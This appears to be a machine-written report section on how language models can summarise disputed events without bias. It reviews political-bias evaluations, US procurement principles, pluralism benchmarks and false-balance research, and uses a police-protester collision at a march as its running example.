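OpenAI's political-bias evaluation, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. It scores answers for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the model's own and one-sided coverage, which is the closest to framing. But the test consists of questions with different political slants, so it wouldn't detect a model that excused officers whenever it summarised an incident report.

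*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, comes closer to the problem of summaries. It defines deception to include creating a false impression through selective emphasis or misleading implication, even when every statement is true. By that standard, "Protester falls at march" could be deceptive if the model had good evidence of a shove. Under the constitution, Claude should also use neutral wording and give balanced information on contested questions, but avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. For the march, this is roughly the combined rule above, although the document sets no threshold for "clear" and doesn't rank the harm to an accused person against the harm to a victim.

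Anthropic's paired test of even-handedness is narrower. Fortune (2025) reports that the aim is for Claude to treat competing viewpoints with equal depth. The test would catch a model that wrote a better defence for the officer than for the protester. It is little help in judging a plain summary, where nobody has asked the model to argue a side, and equal depth would be the wrong goal once footage from a second camera had settled what happened. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) calls for "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced" answers on political topics, but a one-sentence summary can't be comprehensive, and balance may conflict with accuracy.

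### What the US government requires

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" that set two principles for language models bought by federal agencies. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, instructed agencies to put these principles into contracts.

The principle of truth-seeking requires models to acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The video of the march is incomplete and the witnesses contradict each other. On a straightforward reading, a federal agency's summariser should therefore leave the cause open, and both the excusing and the condemning versions would violate the principle.

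Under the second principle, ideological neutrality, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. This permits a labelled argument for either side, but it doesn't clearly cover an accidental default, which is more likely than a deliberate one. If a model excuses officers because of patterns in its training data, nobody encoded that judgement intentionally. The judgement may not be partisan either if the model excuses officers at every kind of march.

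Vought suggests in a footnote that truth-seeking will usually be more relevant than neutrality for software that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Summaries of incidents between police and protesters would need both.

Agencies have since written different contract terms. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued a clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that it covers chatbots and document tools that process government data and have a language model as a material feature. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency dropped an earlier ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. The agency kept the duty to acknowledge uncertainty and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to make models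 accurate and objective. The government may also test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", but Will reports no definition that a contractor could use to decide whether "barged" counts.

The Pentagon kept both principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo that requires compliance and provides template contract language, which officials can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

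Vought's memo lets agencies ask vendors how their system prompts handle information that is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation", and request scores comparing a model's bias and accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. This is the most useful provision for measuring default readings. An agency buying a summariser could use it to ask how often the model excuses people's conduct, condemns it or leaves the question open, and whether this depends on who is involved. But asking is optional, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

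## When should a model present several readings?

Leaving disputed matters open works only if the model's summaries keep the dispute. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) tested this on the Night Attack at Târgoviște, in which Vlad the Impaler, ruler of Wallachia in present-day Romania, attacked the army of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II in 1462. The Romanian Wikipedia article presents Vlad more as a hero, while the Turkish one puts more emphasis on his cruelty.

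The method has three steps:

1. A model extracts the main factual claims from each article, such as a casualty figure.
2. It matches claims that conflict, for example that the attack was a victory and that it was a failed assassination.
3. It writes a summary from the conflicting claims.

The researchers tried four prompts for the last step. A separate model instance then scored the summaries from 0 to 1 for neutrality and for how well they preserved the conflict.

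| Prompt | Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Summarise these sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Academic | Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | Preserve the conflict, say which source claims what, and don't resolve it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard prompt, which is closest to what an ordinary user would type, did worst. With this prompt, the model tried to resolve the conflict between the accounts, often by choosing one side's version of whether the attack had succeeded.

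Creanga and colleagues define a neutral summary as one that attributes claims to their traditions without endorsing any of them. The adversarial prompt gives nearly the same definition as an instruction, so its perfect score mostly shows that the model followed the instruction. The differences between 0.95, 0.97 and 1.00 also mean little, because the test covered only one battle. The standard prompt's low score is better evidence, because the mediator and academic prompts didn't ask for attribution either and still scored at least 0.95. This suggests that a model can preserve a disagreement without detailed instructions, but may need some hint that the disagreement matters.

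The adversarial template also assumes that each source has a single view. The researchers classified the citations in several Wikipedia editions' articles on another battle, at Posada in 1330. In the Romanian article, 91 percent supported the Romanian narrative. In the Hungarian article, 23 percent supported the Romanian narrative and 25 percent the Hungarian one, so "Hungarian sources say" would falsely imply that those sources agree. A summary of the march makes the same mistake if it uses "protesters say" when only one protester has spoken.

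### Keeping the accounts apart

Another approach is to stop the accounts from competing inside a single prompt. Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDS*, designed a system that works like a panel discussion, with one speaker for each document. It answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is law school worth it?" in four steps:

1. A model reads short extracts from all the documents and plans the topics, such as cost and jobs.
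2. For each topic, a moderator model picks the relevant documents and writes a separate question for each one.
3. A speaker model sees only the passages from its own document that best fit the question, and lists facts that support "yes" and facts that support "no".
4. The system files every fact in an outline under its topic, with its stance and document number, and a model writes the summary from the outline.

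The researchers compared this with simpler methods on two collections of debatable questions, with about ten documents per question. GPT-4 wrote all the summaries and was instructed, under every method, to use as many documents as possible. In a separate check, 76 people rated a sample of summaries from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for the collection based on an online debate encyclopedia.

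| Method | Documents cited in the summary | Documents cited per paragraph | Balance of a paragraph | Readability of a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoDS | 87% | 61% | 3.84 | 4.21 |
| Summarise each document, then merge | 79% | 36% | 3.10 | 4.23 |
| All documents in one prompt | 59% | 28% | 2.78 | 4.44 |

The figures for individual paragraphs matter because a summary can be balanced overall while one paragraph gives only the case for "yes" and the next only the case for "no". Much of the improvement seems to come from using separate speakers, since replacing them with a single prompt reduced the share of documents represented in the outline from 78 to 46 percent. Cunningham and colleagues' parliamentary study is consistent with this, because summarising speeches individually reduced the effect of speaking order.

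MoDS assigns a speaker to each document, so three newspapers that copied one police statement would get three speakers. Its main measure of balance also rewards an equal split between "yes" and "no". Balepur and colleagues therefore restrict the task to questions where both answers are equally valid, which excludes "Is the earth flat?" Someone has to decide whether the answers are equally valid before MoDS runs, and for an ambiguous event this is often the hardest part.

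### Overton pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a standard for which answers to include. They call a response *Overton-pluralistic* if it covers every reasonable answer to a question. They count an answer as reasonable if it has "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

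Defining a reasonable view as one that has either evidence or wide support causes problems when a model summarises events. Wide support is a good reason to include a view on whether abortion should be legal, but a poor reason to include one on whether an officer pushed a protester. If a fifth of the country believed a rumour that the protester was a paid actor, the rumour would count as reasonable without any evidence. For claims about what happened, a summariser should treat a view as reasonable only if evidence supports it.

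Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a score. They asked 1,208 Americans about 60 questions, most of them about values. Participants wrote down their own views, voted on other people's, and rated how well answers by eight models represented them. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with distinct viewpoints. A model covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5:

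coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

They found six viewpoints on gun control, so an answer that covers two of them scores 0.33. The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 over all the questions. The score rose only to 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the models covered it. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of perceived slant, models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted. The correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41, but with only seven models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the pattern could easily be chance.

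A newer benchmark, PluralEval, breaks real online discussions into separate claims and compares models' free-text answers with them. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) used it in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* and found that models covered fewer viewpoints once the user had revealed a belief. If the same is true of summaries, someone who asks about "this case of police brutality" is less likely to get the police account than someone who asks what happened.

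A model can raise its coverage by listing every viewpoint it can generate, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs coverage with validity, the share of the model's viewpoints that belong in the reference set. Suppose the record of a collision supports four accounts. A summary that gives ten accounts, including those four, has 100 percent coverage but only 40 percent validity. Over-listing is a realistic risk, because *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from written arguments, found that models tend to overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contains and that people did better than every model tested.

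The scores also depend on the judge's instructions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to give several viewpoints at once. The researchers changed the judge's prompt in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark to suit such answers, and they caution that their adjusted test does not replace the original.

### What a second account can cost

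The best-known objection to presenting several readings is false balance. Boykoff and Boykoff made this criticism of journalism in their 2004 study of climate coverage. About half of the articles they sampled from four leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it, even though climate scientists were far from evenly divided.

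Sorensen and colleagues suggest a possible remedy, which is to add a note about where the evidence lies. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested a strong version of this by showing participants a table of how many film critics liked a film or how many economists agreed with a statement. Some participants saw only the table, while others also saw one comment from each side and knew how Koehler had selected the comments.

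Although everyone had the exact numbers, people who read the two comments were worse at telling issues on which experts largely agreed from issues that divided them. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough on the strong-consensus issues to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that they were about one-third less likely to believe there was consensus.

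Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* reports a more hopeful result. Participants who read a statement emphasising the expert consensus on climate change gave less weight to people who denied it. The two findings are compatible because a clear statement can reduce the damage without removing it.

None of these experiments used witnesses to an event, but they suggest that quoting one witness from each side may make the witnesses seem evenly split, even if the summary also gives the count. If nine of ten witnesses describe a shove, it is safer to report that count without the pair of quotations. A rule of always giving both sides would also reward people with weak cases for issuing denials, since a one-sentence denial from a press office could be given half the summary.

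Listing several accounts can also be a way to avoid a conclusion that the evidence supports. A model that wrote "accounts differ" about every dispute, even those settled by clear footage, would look balanced but be of little use, like the uniformly cautious answers in the matched-pair tests.

Length is a more practical problem. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that their standard requires long answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which adapts the coverage score to statements meant to bridge groups of lawmakers, notes that longer texts could inflate the score. A model trained to raise its score might therefore learn to write more than people want to read.

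Somebody also has to decide which accounts are reasonable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that a coverage score depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible. People polled about Târgoviște in Bucharest would probably list different accounts from people polled in Istanbul, and the American participants in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study might produce neither list.

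When deciding which readings to present, a model summarizing a document can start from the accounts people gave in the record. This only partly settles the choice, because the record may leave out someone's account. If a police report doesn't include the protester's version, the model shouldn't invent one for her. It can write "The report gives only the police account", so that readers know hers is missing.

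### Do readers want several accounts?

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers about 20 divisive political issues. Some answers argued for one side. Others were balanced, giving each side a short paragraph and ending by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. The table shows average approval of GPT-5.4's answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

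| Answer | Readers on the conservative side | Readers on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People slightly preferred answers that took their own side to balanced ones. This gives a company that trains on users' ratings a reason to let its models take sides when a user's side is known. If the reader's side is unknown and readers are evenly split, the balanced answer gets more approval on average (about 0.69) than either one-sided answer (0.61). Ratings of trust and willingness to use the model again were closely correlated with approval.

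Some losses were larger than the average. Approval of balanced answers fell 26 percent among conservatives on abortion and 14 percent among liberals on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disapproving of including the other side at all. One participant wrote that the question of school vouchers did not have two sides. The study deliberately used questions about values, so it doesn't show whether people want two accounts of an event when one is better supported.

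In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to summarizing news. They had models rewrite an article about local officials who could no longer count on federal disaster aid. The four versions were either balanced or one-sided, in either neutral or highly emotional language, and 45 people read each. Of the two versions in neutral language, readers rated the balanced one 4.80 and the one-sided one 5.02 on a seven-point scale of bias. Their trust ratings were 5.27 and 5.20, respectively. Neither difference was significant.

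This could mean that readers don't notice when an article leaves out a perspective, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The researchers measured how evenly the sentences were spread among supporting, opposing and neutral stances, on a scale where 0 is completely one-sided and 1.58 is an even split. The balanced versions scored 1.40 and 1.37, and the supposedly one-sided ones 1.30 and 1.22, so the texts may not have differed much. The researchers also discarded the written answers of 115 of the 225 participants, for reasons that included copied and AI-generated text, but kept their ratings, which would tend to hide a real difference if they were careless.

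After the researchers revealed that AI had modified the article and showed participants the original, average trust fell by about a quarter of a point, although the paper's abstract describes a modest rise. The drop can't be attributed to disclosure alone, because participants could also see what the model had changed.

Even a better experiment of this kind would miss some omissions, because someone who reads only that an officer bumped into a protester can't know that a bystander saw a push.

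### Fact, motive and judgement

Whether a summary needs several readings depends on what people are disagreeing about.

| Dispute | Example from the march | What the summary owes the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Did the officer push her? | Each claim, who made it and what evidence supports it |
| Motive | Did he mean to make her fall? | What he did, what he says about it and any evidence of his intent |
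| Moral judgement | Was the force excessive? | Who thinks so, and by what standard |

A dispute of fact has one right answer, even if nobody knows it yet. Creanga and colleagues give the example of sources that put the casualties of a battle at 15,000 and 1,500. Averaging them would give 8,250, a number that neither source supports. The summary should report both figures, and should also note if one comes from a burial record and the other from a poem written a century later. As the evidence improves, the readings should narrow to one. The summary can still include a refuted claim if it matters that someone made it, but it should make clear that the claim is false.

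Models should be more cautious about presenting several readings of a motive, because the evidence is usually indirect and they can easily produce plausible reasons. If nothing in the record supports either motive, "He may have wanted to clear the road, or to punish her" is two guesses, even if it looks even-handed. If the officer says he was clearing the road and a colleague says the officer had threatened the marchers, the summary should include both statements.

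People who watch the same clear footage may agree on what happened but disagree about whether a push was excessive. On moral questions like this, wide support is a good reason to treat a view as reasonable. The balanced format that Stray and colleagues tested suits such questions best. But a short summary of an incident doesn't have to present a debate that nobody in the record had. If an inquiry has ruled on the officer's conduct, the summary can report the ruling and attribute it to the inquiry.

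One word can combine all three kinds of claim. "Collided" describes contact, "shoved" usually adds intent, and "brutality" adds a verdict. Separating these claims sometimes shows that two accounts conflict less than they seem to. At Târgoviște, "victory" and "failed assassination" could describe the same night, since Mehmed survived but Vlad may still have damaged his army. The police may call the collision an accident because they believe the officer never pushed the protester, or because they accept that he pushed her while trying to keep his balance. In the second case, their account and the bystander's could both be true, and a summary that set one against the other would wrongly suggest that they disagree about whether he pushed her, when they disagree only about his motive.

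### When there is only one sentence

Attribution is the usual remedy in a short text, but it can fail when there is room for only one account. "Police say protester's fall was an accident" is accurate and attributed, but it gives readers only the police version. "Protester says officer shoved her" gives only hers. In a headline, it is better to leave out both accounts and state that the cause is disputed, as in "Protester falls in collision with officer, cause disputed". That takes eight words and, unlike "Protester falls at march", mentions the officer.

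"Disputed" means only that people disagree, which would be true even if the police denied what clear footage showed. "It is not established whether he pushed her" is a claim about the evidence, so it is more useful when true, but it also commits the model to more. An inquiry may have settled the question since a newspaper article was published, so a model that has read only the article and has not checked further should write "the article does not establish whether he pushed her".

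A full sentence often has room for both accounts. The summaries below use the silent video and the newspaper article from the comparison of the five default policies. They attribute "pushed" to the people who said it and "barged" to the newspaper. They also mention that the bystander is independent, because readers need that to weigh her account. The first sentence of the summary paragraph includes only details that neither side is known to dispute, since some people will read no further.

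A model can present both readings in one sentence: "A protester fell when she and an officer collided at a march; she and a bystander say he pushed her, and police say it was an accident."

A protester fell when she and a police officer collided at the edge of a road during a march. She says he shoved her, and a bystander with no connection to either side says she saw him push the protester. Police say the collision was an accident. A 20-second silent video shows them walking towards each other and colliding, but other people block the view of the officer's arms, so these sources do not establish whether he pushed her. The newspaper wrote in its headline that he "barges" her to the ground. Neither source includes the officer's own explanation or any official finding about his conduct.
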